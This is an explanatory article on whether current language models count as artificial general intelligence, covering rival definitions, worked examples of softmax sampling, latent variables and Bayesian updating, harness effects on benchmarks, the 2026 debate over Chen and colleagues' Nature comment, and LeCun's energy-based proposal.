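# Are current language models artificial general intelligence? The dispute over latent variables, uncertainty and planning

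## What the question means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do most cognitive tasks a person can do. Researchers disagree about exactly where the threshold lies, and therefore about whether today's large language models, the neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, have crossed it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes his company has reached AGI, according to Fried (2026) in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Earlier in the year, Todd had concluded in *Do we already have AGI?* that we did not, because models that beat nearly everyone at some cognitive tasks still did worse than almost everyone at others.

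Part of the dispute is about what "AGI" means. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties. *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes the psychologist Alison Gopnik as saying that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural".

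The rest of the dispute is about how language models work. Some critics hold that, however well the models score, they lack mechanisms that general intelligence needs: hidden variables that stand for different interpretations of the same input, a Bayesian way of handling uncertainty (one that revises probabilities as evidence comes in), and goal-directed search. Even if the models do lack these mechanisms, they could still be AGI, depending on how the term is defined.

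### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(token i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the text so far is "The doctor ordered a blood", and only three tokens have scores high enough to matter: "test" with 3, "sample" with 2 and "orange" with 0. The exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1, so the probabilities are roughly 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. The software then draws one token at random with those probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Before the softmax, the software divides the scores by a setting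 called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "test" rises to 88%, and the output becomes more predictable.

In the first and longest phase of training, developers adjust the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in a huge body of text. These are probabilities of tokens, so they don't necessarily measure degrees of belief. For example, if a model splits its probability between "flu" and "influenza", the split doesn't indicate uncertainty about the diagnosis, because both words name the same illness.

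Each token also gets a fixed number of processing steps, because it passes through each of the network's layers once. The amount of computation grows with the length of the text so far, but the network cannot take extra passes when the next token is the answer to a hard sum. A problem that needs more steps in a row than the network has layers cannot be worked through in one pass.

A model can get around this limit by writing out its reasoning. To multiply 47 by 86, for example, it can write that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, then add them to get 4,042. The network runs another pass for each token it writes, and later passes can use the tokens already written.

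Reinforcement learning makes models much better at this. Developers set the model problems, sample many attempts at each, score the attempts (often automatically, by checking the final answer) and adjust the weights to make the choices in successful attempts more likely. A reasoning model is a language model that has been trained this way and writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It still produces one token at a time, so "next-token predictor" fairly describes its output. The phrase is out of date as a description of what the training aimed at, because this later stage rewards reaching the right answer even if the steps don't resemble anything a person wrote.

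### What a system does and how it does it

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an "employment test", under which a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do the jobs people are paid to do. The examples in his lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and roofer's helper. A language model without a body fails the test because it cannot do the last of these jobs. *What is AGI?* (2013), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, treats the employment test as more demanding than one in which a robot enrols at a university and earns a degree.

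OpenAI's charter similarly defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a system could qualify without being able to do every job, such as roofing. But it would have to do most jobs better than the average employee, and without constant supervision.

The most detailed definition of this family comes from Google DeepMind, where Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed "Levels of AGI" in *Position*. The levels rate a system by how well it performs and across how wide a range of tasks. An "Emerging" AGI equals or slightly beats an unskilled human. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert" one the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th. At the top level, the system outperforms everybody. They thought "Competent" came closest to what most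 people had meant by AGI. The definition requires a system to learn new skills and know when to ask for help, but not to do physical tasks such as those of a roofer's helper.

All three definitions concern what a system can do. Morris and colleagues made this an explicit principle, "capabilities, not processes". Two of the nine earlier definitions they reviewed depended on how a system works. One was the philosopher John Searle's "strong AI", in which a suitably programmed computer really has a mind and understands. The other was Mark Gubrud's from 1997, the first known use of the term "artificial general intelligence", which required systems to rival the human brain "in complexity and speed" as well as in usefulness. Morris and colleagues set both aside for practical reasons. There is no agreed way to detect consciousness, and the success of networks that learn quite differently from people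 suggests that brain-like processes are not strictly necessary. They added in a footnote that research into the inner workings of networks might one day make process-based measures usable.

The problem with performance definitions is that somebody has to choose the tasks. Morris and colleagues left open which tasks belong on the list and what share of them a system must pass, though they expected the share to be very high but short of 100%, since people also do better at some tasks than others. For this reason, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 comparison of AGI definitions, gives the Levels only partial credit for testability. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, goes further and argues that the claim "this system is AGI" has no definite content until the speaker fixes the tasks, how often each comes up, the scoring and the resources allowed, including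 tools. So two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a system is AGI. Majumdar's argument seems logically right, if a little strict for ordinary speech.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had tried to avoid choosing tasks by including all of them. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they defined intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then wrote that down as

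Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The agent π is anything that turns a history of observations, rewards and actions into a choice of the next action. Each μ is an environment, which can be any world or game whose rules a computer program could specify, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, capped at 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Nobody can compute K exactly, so nobody can compute the score either. The measure also has no pass mark, and Legg and Hutter did not know how well a human would score. Critics have objected to the weighting in particular. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to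 simplicity. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses the score as its formal, though hypothetical, measure of progress.

The formula places no limits on an agent's inner workings, but an agent can still score lower because it lacks a particular mechanism. Legg and Hutter give the example of a playground slide. In round k, an agent at the bottom can rest, for a reward of 2^(−k−4), or climb, for no reward. An agent that climbs slides down in the next round and receives 2^(−k), where k is the number of that next round. Over the first two rounds, resting twice earns 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.05, while climbing and sliding earns 0.25. An agent that maximises only its next reward will stay at the bottom, apart from occasional random moves. Its score will be lower because it doesn't plan, even though the definition doesn't mention planning.

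An agent can get a high score without a planner. One hard-wired to climb does well on the slide and will fail only in some other environment where climbing is a bad idea. Having a planner doesn't guarantee a high score either. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, searched ahead superbly but gets a very low universal score because it could only play chess.

AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, has everything the critics require. It weighs every environment that fits its history, and it works through the possible futures before each action. But no computer can run AIXI, and a result about the best possible agent does not show that every good agent must work the same way.

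If a critic proved that a language model contains no search procedure, the model would not be AGI under a definition that requires search. Under a performance definition, the critic would also have to find tasks that people can typically do and that the model cannot do adequately because it lacks search. One isolated failure would not be enough, since the pass mark is probably below 100%.

The proof would still be useful, because any test samples only some tasks. Majumdar shows that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can undo a system's claim to generality, and a known gap in the system's machinery is a good hint about where to look for such a change. The gap is a reason to expect failures, but someone still has to test for them.

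The two kinds of criterion overlap, since some of the disputed mechanisms also appear as abilities on performance lists. Morris and colleagues include calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy, among the skills that an AGI test should cover. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later DeepMind paper, lists ten faculties that a general system should have, including planning (as part of "executive functions") and the monitoring of one's own thinking. It proposes to test all ten by results alone, against a sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that cannot plan to struggle with long, multi-step tasks, but they add that such links between faculties and real work still need empirical support. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had already turned a list of ten abilities into a percentage score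 in 2025.

### A doctor with three diagnoses in mind

Medical diagnosis uses all three abilities that language models allegedly lack. Suppose a patient has chest pain and shortness of breath. The cause could be pneumonia, a blood clot in the lung or a strained muscle. The doctor cannot observe it directly, so it is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that helps explain what is observed. Critics who say that language models lack latent variables mean, roughly, that a model goes straight from the words of the complaint to the words of an answer, without any internal state that represents a clot as opposed to a strain.

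The doctor considers some of the three causes more likely than others. Muscle strain is common, so it may start out as the most likely, but a fever then makes pneumonia more probable. The probabilities after taking the evidence into account are called the posterior. When the hypotheses are possible hidden states of a situation, as they are here, the whole distribution over them is also called a belief state. Part of the doctor's uncertainty is epistemic, which means that it comes from lack of knowledge and a scan would reduce it. The rest is aleatoric, which means that it comes from chance in the process itself, such as whether this patient will react badly to a drug that upsets one person in twenty, and no further test would remove it. If the doctor is well calibrated, diagnoses given with 70% confidence turn out right about 70% of the time. The alleged gap is that a model can produce a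 fluent diagnosis without any such probabilities behind it.

The doctor then has to decide which test to run first. A quick blood test can rule out a clot in a low-risk patient, so it makes sense to try that before a scan that involves radiation. If the patient is getting worse quickly, the scan comes first. Making this decision is an example of planning, which means choosing actions by working out where different sequences of them would lead and comparing the results with a goal. Planning requires a world model, an internal model that predicts how the situation will change, including in response to the doctor's actions. Critics say that language models recite sensible-looking sequences of actions without predicting the results or comparing them with a goal.

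These abilities build on one another, which makes failures hard to trace. The right order of tests depends on how likely each diagnosis is, and the doctor can't judge that without first distinguishing the possible diagnoses. If a model chooses the wrong test, the fault could lie in any of the three abilities.

Success is ambiguous too. A nurse following a good printed flowchart may order exactly the tests the doctor would have ordered, but whoever drew up the chart did the weighing and the planning. The difference doesn't matter for most patients, but it does for one whose symptoms are not on the chart. Much of the argument over language models is about how often they face comparable cases and how they handle them.

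### Two senses of "bank"

The idea of a latent variable has a standard formula. Let x be the text so far, y a possible continuation and z an interpretation of the text. Then

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) · p(y|x,z)

To get the probability of a continuation, we multiply the probability of each interpretation by the probability the continuation would have if that interpretation were correct, then add up the results.

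Take "She walked down to the bank with her", and let y be the word "rod". The bank may be the side of a river or a place that keeps money. With made-up numbers, say the river sense has probability 0.7 and the money sense 0.3. Say also that "rod" comes next with probability 0.2 if the bank is a river bank and 0.01 if it is the other kind. Then

p(rod|x) = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.14 + 0.003 = 0.143

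Once the word "rod" appears, the probabilities of the two senses should change. The river sense contributed 0.14 of the 0.143, so by Bayes' rule its new probability, called the posterior, is 0.14 / 0.143, or about 98%. Talk of savings accounts should now be very unlikely.

Being able to write a language model's output as a sum over interpretations is no evidence that the network computes such a sum. The network outputs only the number 0.143, which many different sums would produce. For example, if the two senses were equally likely, and "rod" had probability 0.276 under the river sense and still 0.01 under the other, the total would again be 0.143. The formula is also a theorem of probability, so it holds for any variable z, including whether the author of the sentence was left-handed.

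Better evidence would be a pattern of activity inside the network that differs between the two senses and that changes the later words when researchers alter it. Behaviour over several words is also evidence, because a system that had merely blended the two senses might write "rod" and go on to "and asked about a mortgage". Reliably avoiding that sort of nonsense is enough for someone who cares only about performance, but anyone interested in the mechanism will also want to look inside the network.

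### The model and its harness

So far "the model" has meant the network and the text it writes. In use, a model usually runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and feedback. According to *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), the harness determines how the model gets its tools, what stays in its context (the text it works from), how errors come back to it and when the agent retries or stops.

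The harness, meaning the software around a model, can change the result a great deal. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects cases in which only the harness changed. On one set of programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% in one harness and 34% in another, and GPT-5 went from 46% to 12%. Those models are from 2025, but the effect persists. Across the 66 configurations in *Finding the Right Fit*, even the ranking of models depends on the harness. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, Claude beat GPT in one harness and lost to it in three others, by as much as 30 points.

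*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks and found a much smaller effect of the harness. The choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variation in success and failure, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. The harness figure is low partly because the tasks differed much more than the models or harnesses did. The harness mostly affected token use, with one model using twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another.

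Poor connections between a harness and a benchmark may account for some of the larger gaps. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A bad fit can therefore hide most of what a model can do. It is less clear whether a good harness adds much beyond a decent one, and the paper finds that the better harness helps some models and hurts others.

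Which of these things is the candidate for AGI? Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together and because people use the whole system. They concede that this makes a model more intelligent whenever someone improves its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. To partly remedy this, they would give the human comparison group the same tools. Todd doubts that today's models already have the raw intelligence and lack only the right software, because some of the gaps look to him like gaps in raw skill. He adds that software nobody has built yet can't make today's systems AGI.

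The choice matters a good deal for the three alleged gaps. An ordinary program can keep a list of diagnoses, update their probabilities by Bayes' rule and search through possible sequences of tests, using the language model only to suggest candidates and estimate numbers. That system would have latent variables, a posterior and a planner even if the network had none of them. Someone with a performance criterion can just measure what the system achieves, but someone with a mechanism criterion has to say whether the mechanism must be in the network's weights. Reasoning models make that harder to answer, because a model that writes out three diagnoses and compares them does part of its reasoning in its own text.

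## The case that current models are already generally intelligent

People who think today's models are already AGI usually judge them by what they do. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue this way in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, and conclude that it does. They are two philosophers, a machine-learning theorist and a linguist.

Chen and colleagues think we should judge whether machines are intelligent the same way we judge other people. With people, they write, "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads", a passage quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post about the comment on the philosophy blog Daily Nous. We talk to them, watch them solve problems and draw a conclusion. No single conversation or exam proves that someone is intelligent, but the evidence accumulates.

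The argument starts from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and refines it into sufficient breadth and depth. Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means doing well in them. The argument uses clear cases to set what counts as sufficient. For example, people have general intelligence, but a pocket calculator doesn't, even though it multiplies quickly.

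According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, the comment does not require a generally intelligent system to be perfect, because experts make mistakes in their own fields, or to master everything, because nobody does. The system also need not work like a human brain or be superintelligent.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and decent conversation. In a March 2025 Turing test, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues say that the best models meet the first two tiers and that almost no human meets the third. They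 conclude that "insofar as individual humans have general intelligence, current LLMs do, too".

A lot depends on the word "individual". A historian who knows no chemistry is still generally intelligent, so a model can have gaps too. But the historian could learn some chemistry in a year of classes, and we probably give people credit for what they could learn as well as what they know. Chen and colleagues come closest to this point when they discuss how much data models need. They say that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is as good as one who took a year. That seems right about chess masters, but it doesn't cover a model that can't reach the level once its training is over. Elisa Freschi objects at Daily Nous that the difference in data is itself a clue, because a baby recognises patterns without the billions of examples a model needs.

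### The 2023 version

The computer scientists Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had made a similar case more than two years earlier in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared the models of 2023 with ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but its users could program it to do almost any calculation. Likewise, they argued, the models made up citations and got simple sums wrong but were already general in topics, tasks, languages and kinds of input (images and sound as well as text).

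They put most weight on a fifth kind of generality, which they called instructability. A user can describe a new task in the prompt or give a few examples of it, and the model will attempt it without further training. Earlier systems did only the tasks their engineers intended.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also answered critics who say that models lack the right machinery. They called a criticism "prescriptive" if it requires a system to work in a certain way as well as pass the test. They rejected such criticisms because they thought passing should be enough, and that if it isn't, the test should be improved. An "empirical" criticism is a claim that a certain design won't work, and a system with that design refutes it by passing the test. Gary Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, replied by pointing to earlier cases of premature optimism, such as Marvin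 Minsky's apparent belief in the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in a summer.

The 2023 claim by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig covered only information tasks that people can pose and answer in words and that somebody can score. They wanted a scorecard with many dimensions instead of a yes-or-no answer, and said only that the most important parts of AGI were in place.

### World models, hallucination and agency

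Chen and colleagues answer a string of objections, and some of their answers bear directly on the three alleged gaps.

Chen and colleagues respond to the objection that language models have no world model by arguing that having one "requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed". By this standard, a language model that can predict what would have happened to the milk if the fridge had been off all weekend has, to that extent, a world model. Ali Hasan points out at Daily Nous that this conflicts with Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man follows a rulebook for Chinese characters and gives sensible replies without understanding a word. Hasan adds that Chen and colleagues don't address it.

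The reply turns a claim about what is inside the model into a claim about its answers, which is fair under a performance criterion. But there is also a more practical worry, which is that the milk question is easy for any model trained on a lot of text about milk. A better test would use a situation nobody has written about, change several things in a row, and make the answer depend on a cause the text never mentions, like the clot in the patient's lung.

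They reply that hallucination, the models' habit of stating falsehoods fluently, is becoming rarer, and that people also have false memories and biases, which they often assert with confidence. This answers the objection that general intelligence requires never being wrong, but not the objection about uncertainty, which concerns whether a system knows when it is likely to be wrong. Another commenter at Daily Nous says that a philosophy professor can tell us roughly where their knowledge ends, and that we could check this against their mistakes. The commenter bets that a model's mistakes would be "completely unpredictable", a claim about calibration that experiments can test.

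In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell asks why a system that beats people at advanced mathematics sometimes fails at primary-school problems. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) takes such failures as a reason to expect "strange intelligence", an odd mixture of superhuman and subhuman ability. It treats general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments. By that standard, one strange error doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, but enough of them in ordinary tasks would.

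Chen and colleagues concede that models do not form independent goals or act unprompted, but they say that intelligence doesn't require agency. They give the example of the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers correctly but only when asked.

Will Conner finds this too quick. In the same discussion, Conner suggests that a generally intelligent system might have to form new goals in new situations, and that the oracle example assumes otherwise without argument. A commenter in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), another philosophy blog's discussion of the comment, develops the argument more fully: in an open-ended situation nobody has specified the task, so the system has to work out what is worth doing, and if the user does that, the generality belongs to the user. The reply there is that reasoning models already set themselves subgoals, drop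 them at dead ends and return to earlier ones. The same commenter thinks that companies leave out independent goals because they want predictable products.

Whoever is right about that, the oracle example doesn't settle whether models can plan. Choosing a goal is a different ability from finding a way to reach it. Deep Blue never decided to play chess, but it searched ahead very well. An oracle that told the doctor which test to run first might have compared possible sequences of tests, or it might have repeated standard advice.

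### Claims without a test

In July 2026 the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson said that AI had passed a common-sense notion of AGI. Yann LeCun, who favours a different architecture, responded by pointing to robots and to continuous data, meaning signals such as video that aren't naturally divided into tokens. Both objections are weak under a definition that excludes physical tasks, unless the problems with robots come from a poor grasp of how objects behave, which would be a cognitive failing and would affect other tasks too. Wilson's standard is also hard to test, because people disagree about what the common-sense notion of AGI is.

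The claims from industry came in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman told reporters that people may one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said it might be the previous model, Astra or the next one, but that somewhere in there "we're going to cross most people's AGI threshold".

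Asked whether AGI needs a model that keeps learning, Brockman said it makes no difference whether memory sits in the network's weights or in notes the system writes for itself, as long as the system learns from its users and adapts. This is a possible answer to the worry about the historian, because a model with notes can learn something after its training. How far notes can replace training is an open question, though Brockman says they have gone "unreasonably far".

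Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". TechSpot (2026) noted that Nvidia sells chips used for AI and that this was Huang's second such announcement of the year. In the first, he had cited the popularity of AI agents. Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Forrester also criticized Marcus, who had helped write one definition of AGI and then turned to a list of ten tasks, some of which look more like superintelligence. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age.

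A few days later, the AGI Society, a research association, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, test or threshold. The society compared Astra's results with researchers' proposals for testing AGI, including Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test, a coffee-making test for robots, DeepMind's Levels of AGI, and ten tasks from Marcus and Miles Brundage, of which completing eight would count as strong evidence of generality. It found that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

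The society also found that the results were uneven and incomplete. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard math problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0. Astra did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, but the makers of that benchmark say that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. For the imitation game, the society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models, and nobody had tested Astra directly on several of the other proposed dimensions.

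Astra scored 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge. In February, a commenter at Leiter Reports had cited scores between 2% and 14% on the same exam as proof that models still had far to go.

OpenAI also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This seems to belong in Chen and colleagues' superhuman tier, which they had said AGI didn't need to reach. But as the AGI Society points out, the solution came from an internal model more capable than Astra, so it doesn't show that Astra is AGI. Unlike a person's achievements, a company's can come from several systems, and it is easy to add them up as if they came from one.

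### The lookup table

The philosopher Tim Maudlin's objection would stand even if a model passed every test on the society's list. Maudlin writes at Daily Nous that a large enough table could, in principle, hold a good reply to every possible typed input. The table would do any task that involves a keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent. The intelligence would belong only to the people who filled it in. So intelligence can't consist of producing the right behaviour. This objection is about mechanism, since the table's answers are assumed to be perfect.

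Such a table could never exist. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ (50,000¹⁰⁰) possible inputs of just 100 tokens, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin grants this but says it is irrelevant, because the example is about what the concept of intelligence means.

The argument works as a point about the concept of intelligence. But Chen and colleagues say that behaviour is evidence of intelligence, and evidence doesn't have to be proof. The strength of that evidence depends heavily on the size of the network. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights stores about 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so it can't contain a separate entry for more than a tiny fraction of its possible inputs. It has to compute its answers to the rest from something more general.

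Maudlin adds that language models prove that a system smaller than the universe can produce good outputs without being intelligent. This assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is what is in dispute.

Maudlin has another argument that I think is stronger, to borrow the phrase of many a seminar, and it needs no table.

 

Maudlin says we start from what intelligence is in our own case and credit others with it when we have reason to think they do something similar. Part of that reason is knowing that a human produced an answer without a phone to hand. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but would have to look harder after learning that the shop also stocks good wax apples. Similarly, Maudlin thinks it isn't biased to require more evidence of intelligence from a computer than from a person.

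Bayes' rule shows how much difference this can make. The odds that a candidate is broadly competent, after it passes an exam, are

odds after = odds before × P(pass | competent) / P(pass | not competent)

In a hypothetical example, a broadly competent candidate passes a law exam 80% of the time, and a person without broad competence passes 5% of the time. If the odds of competence were even before the exam, a pass raises the probability to about 94%. A model trained on thousands of similar questions might pass 60% of the time even without broad competence. If the odds were again even, a pass would raise the probability that the model is broadly competent to only about 57%.

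Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had made this point themselves, although it weakens their own case, when they warned that developers often tune a model to the exact types of question on an exam. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, goes further and calls it circular to use the same tests to build a system and to judge it. That is true of tests the developers trained for. If a new kind of test cuts the 60% to 10%, a pass brings the probability back up to 89%. An unsolved mathematical problem is a good test in this respect because no solution existed to memorise, although it tests only mathematics.

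### Only one black box

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and models as two black boxes to compare by their outputs. We don't fully know how human minds work, so we have no alternative to intelligence as an explanation when people behave intelligently. We do know how language models work, because engineers built them to predict tokens. Vannacci thinks that this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, and that anyone who also attributes intelligence to them must show that the mechanism can't account for their behaviour. *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a longer Italian version, adds that a system can be too complex to trace step by step without being mysterious in principle.

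This objection is also about mechanism, and it is weaker than Maudlin's. Engineers know how the network is trained and laid out, but that isn't enough to know what procedure it has learned for, say, solving an equation. Leon Bergen, one of the four who wrote the comment, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Next-token prediction is also only part of a reasoning model's training.

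Vannacci's standard of proof is the bigger problem. Everything a physical system does can be explained by some physical mechanism. If neuroscientists fully explained the brain, Vannacci's rule would seem to imply that people were no longer intelligent, or at least that we no longer had reason to think so. Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle, but it is hard to see how any machine with a known design could qualify. A more useful question is whether the mechanism includes what critics say is missing, which researchers can investigate by looking inside the network.

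### A definition that moves

Daniel Story, also at Daily Nous, argues that Chen and colleagues are inconsistent. They define AGI by what humans can do, but when critics say that a system without a body can't do some of those things, they call this an "anthropocentric bias". They point out that we would consider an alien who talked to us by radio intelligent, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't make him less intelligent. Story replies that the alien might be intelligent without having AGI as they define it, because it would lack human abilities such as motor control. Conner adds that Hawking had a body and set his own goals.

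The charge is fair to the wording, but Chen and colleagues could easily repair the argument by saying from the start that moving one's limbs isn't a cognitive task, much as Morris and colleagues left physical tasks out of their Levels. Spatial reasoning would stay on the list of relevant tasks, since it is cognitive even when no limb moves. One commenter at Leiter Reports described models that could draw a possum but put the label "ear" on its foot. Another blamed the way developers had attached vision to language models, and expected them to fix it within one to three years. Story's objection therefore becomes a question of how well models perform and which tasks belong on the list.

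The comment makes a larger shift earlier, when it replaces "almost all cognitive tasks" with "sufficient breadth and depth". A system could be strong in five domains and still fail at many things that most people can do. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly objects that the comment moves from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that suggests something much grander. Because the paper describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities", it answers the title question yes in one sense and no in another.

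In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the original meaning of AGI, which they give as robust and flexible competence across many environments. The original meaning is less clear-cut than that, since Gubrud's 1997 definition also set a brain-like standard. But robustness is a reasonable requirement even if it wasn't part of the first definition.

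Their other arguments mix questions about how a system works with questions about how well it performs. One draws on a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen. Nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. Success at one task may come from a process that won't carry over to other tasks, which is a good reason to test those too. But the experiment doesn't show that a system that also succeeded at the other tasks would lack general intelligence.

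Quattrociocchi and colleagues have more direct evidence from a 2025 comparison of how people and models rate the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings even when the input included a warning about the uncertainty. The researchers present this as a difference in the underlying process, but it is also a difference in performance, and it would mislead anyone who relied on the ratings.

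Some of their evidence has aged quickly. Early in 2026, they played down the models' solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, saying that the models had quickly recombined known techniques and that some of the problems were just obscure. The Navier–Stokes problem is too well known for that objection. Their complaints about long tasks, and about how much people must do to set up and correct the work, are harder to answer with a theorem. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that there must be some trivial task that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot, and promised to eat a hat if there wasn't.

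## The case that models lack latent variables and a world model to plan with

Yann LeCun is the best-known critic who thinks that language models lack the machinery for general intelligence. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist for about twelve years. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) begins with how quickly people learn. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving systems needed vast amounts of data and were still less reliable. He attributes this to the world model the teenager has built since infancy by watching things move and fall. With it, the teenager can predict that a car will skid if it takes a bend too fast, without having to try it.

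A system that plans has to predict the results of its actions. Because the world is only partly predictable, the system has to represent several possible futures, and LeCun thinks it needs latent variables to do that. He thinks language models have no abstract latent variables, so they can't explore different interpretations of an input or search for the best way to reach a goal.

### The car at the fork

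In the lecture slides *From Machine Learning to Autonomous Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) says that reading handwriting involves latent variables. Knowing where each letter ends helps, but nothing on the page marks the boundaries. Typed words without spaces pose the same problem, since "nowhere" could also be "now here".

LeCun's proposal uses a function E(x, y, z), called the energy, which is low when its three inputs fit together and high when they don't. Here x is what the system has observed, y is a possible continuation and z is the latent variable. To find out how well y fits x, the system looks for the value of z that makes the energy lowest:

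F(x, y) = min over z of E(x, y, z)

In LeCun's main example, x is a picture of a car coming to a fork in the road, y is a picture taken a few seconds later, and z represents whether the car turned left or right.

Some made-up numbers show why z matters. Suppose a car that turns left ends up at −10 metres, a car that turns right ends up at +10, and half of the cars go each way. A predictor with no latent variable has to give a single position p. Its average squared error is

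½(p + 10)² + ½(p − 10)² = p² + 100

This is smallest when p is 0, so the best single prediction puts the car on the grass between the two roads, where no car goes. Dawid and LeCun (2023) explain in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* that the same averaging produces blur in images.

With z added, the predictor gives −10 when z is "left" and +10 when z is "right", and the energy is the squared distance between the prediction and the car's actual position. For a car at +9, the energy is 361 with "left" and 1 with "right", so F is 1 and the system infers that the car turned right. For a car on the grass at 0, the energy is 100 either way. Both roads now get low energy and the grass gets high energy.

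The sum in the "bank" example weighted each interpretation by its probability. Taking the minimum keeps only the best-fitting interpretation, so both roads have an energy of zero even if nine cars in ten turn right. LeCun's design can restore the probabilities by adding a penalty on z equal to the negative logarithm of z's probability, which would be about 0.1 for "right" and 2.3 for "left".

LeCun's proposal uses energies because turning them into probabilities requires dividing by a total over every possible y, which nobody can compute for something like video. Dawid and LeCun argue that a driver only needs the right option to get the best score. They acknowledge that energies come in arbitrary units, so we can't directly compare those of two separately trained models, and that uncertainty is harder to interpret. The proposal would therefore give a system latent variables without necessarily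 giving it the calibrated probabilities that other critics want.

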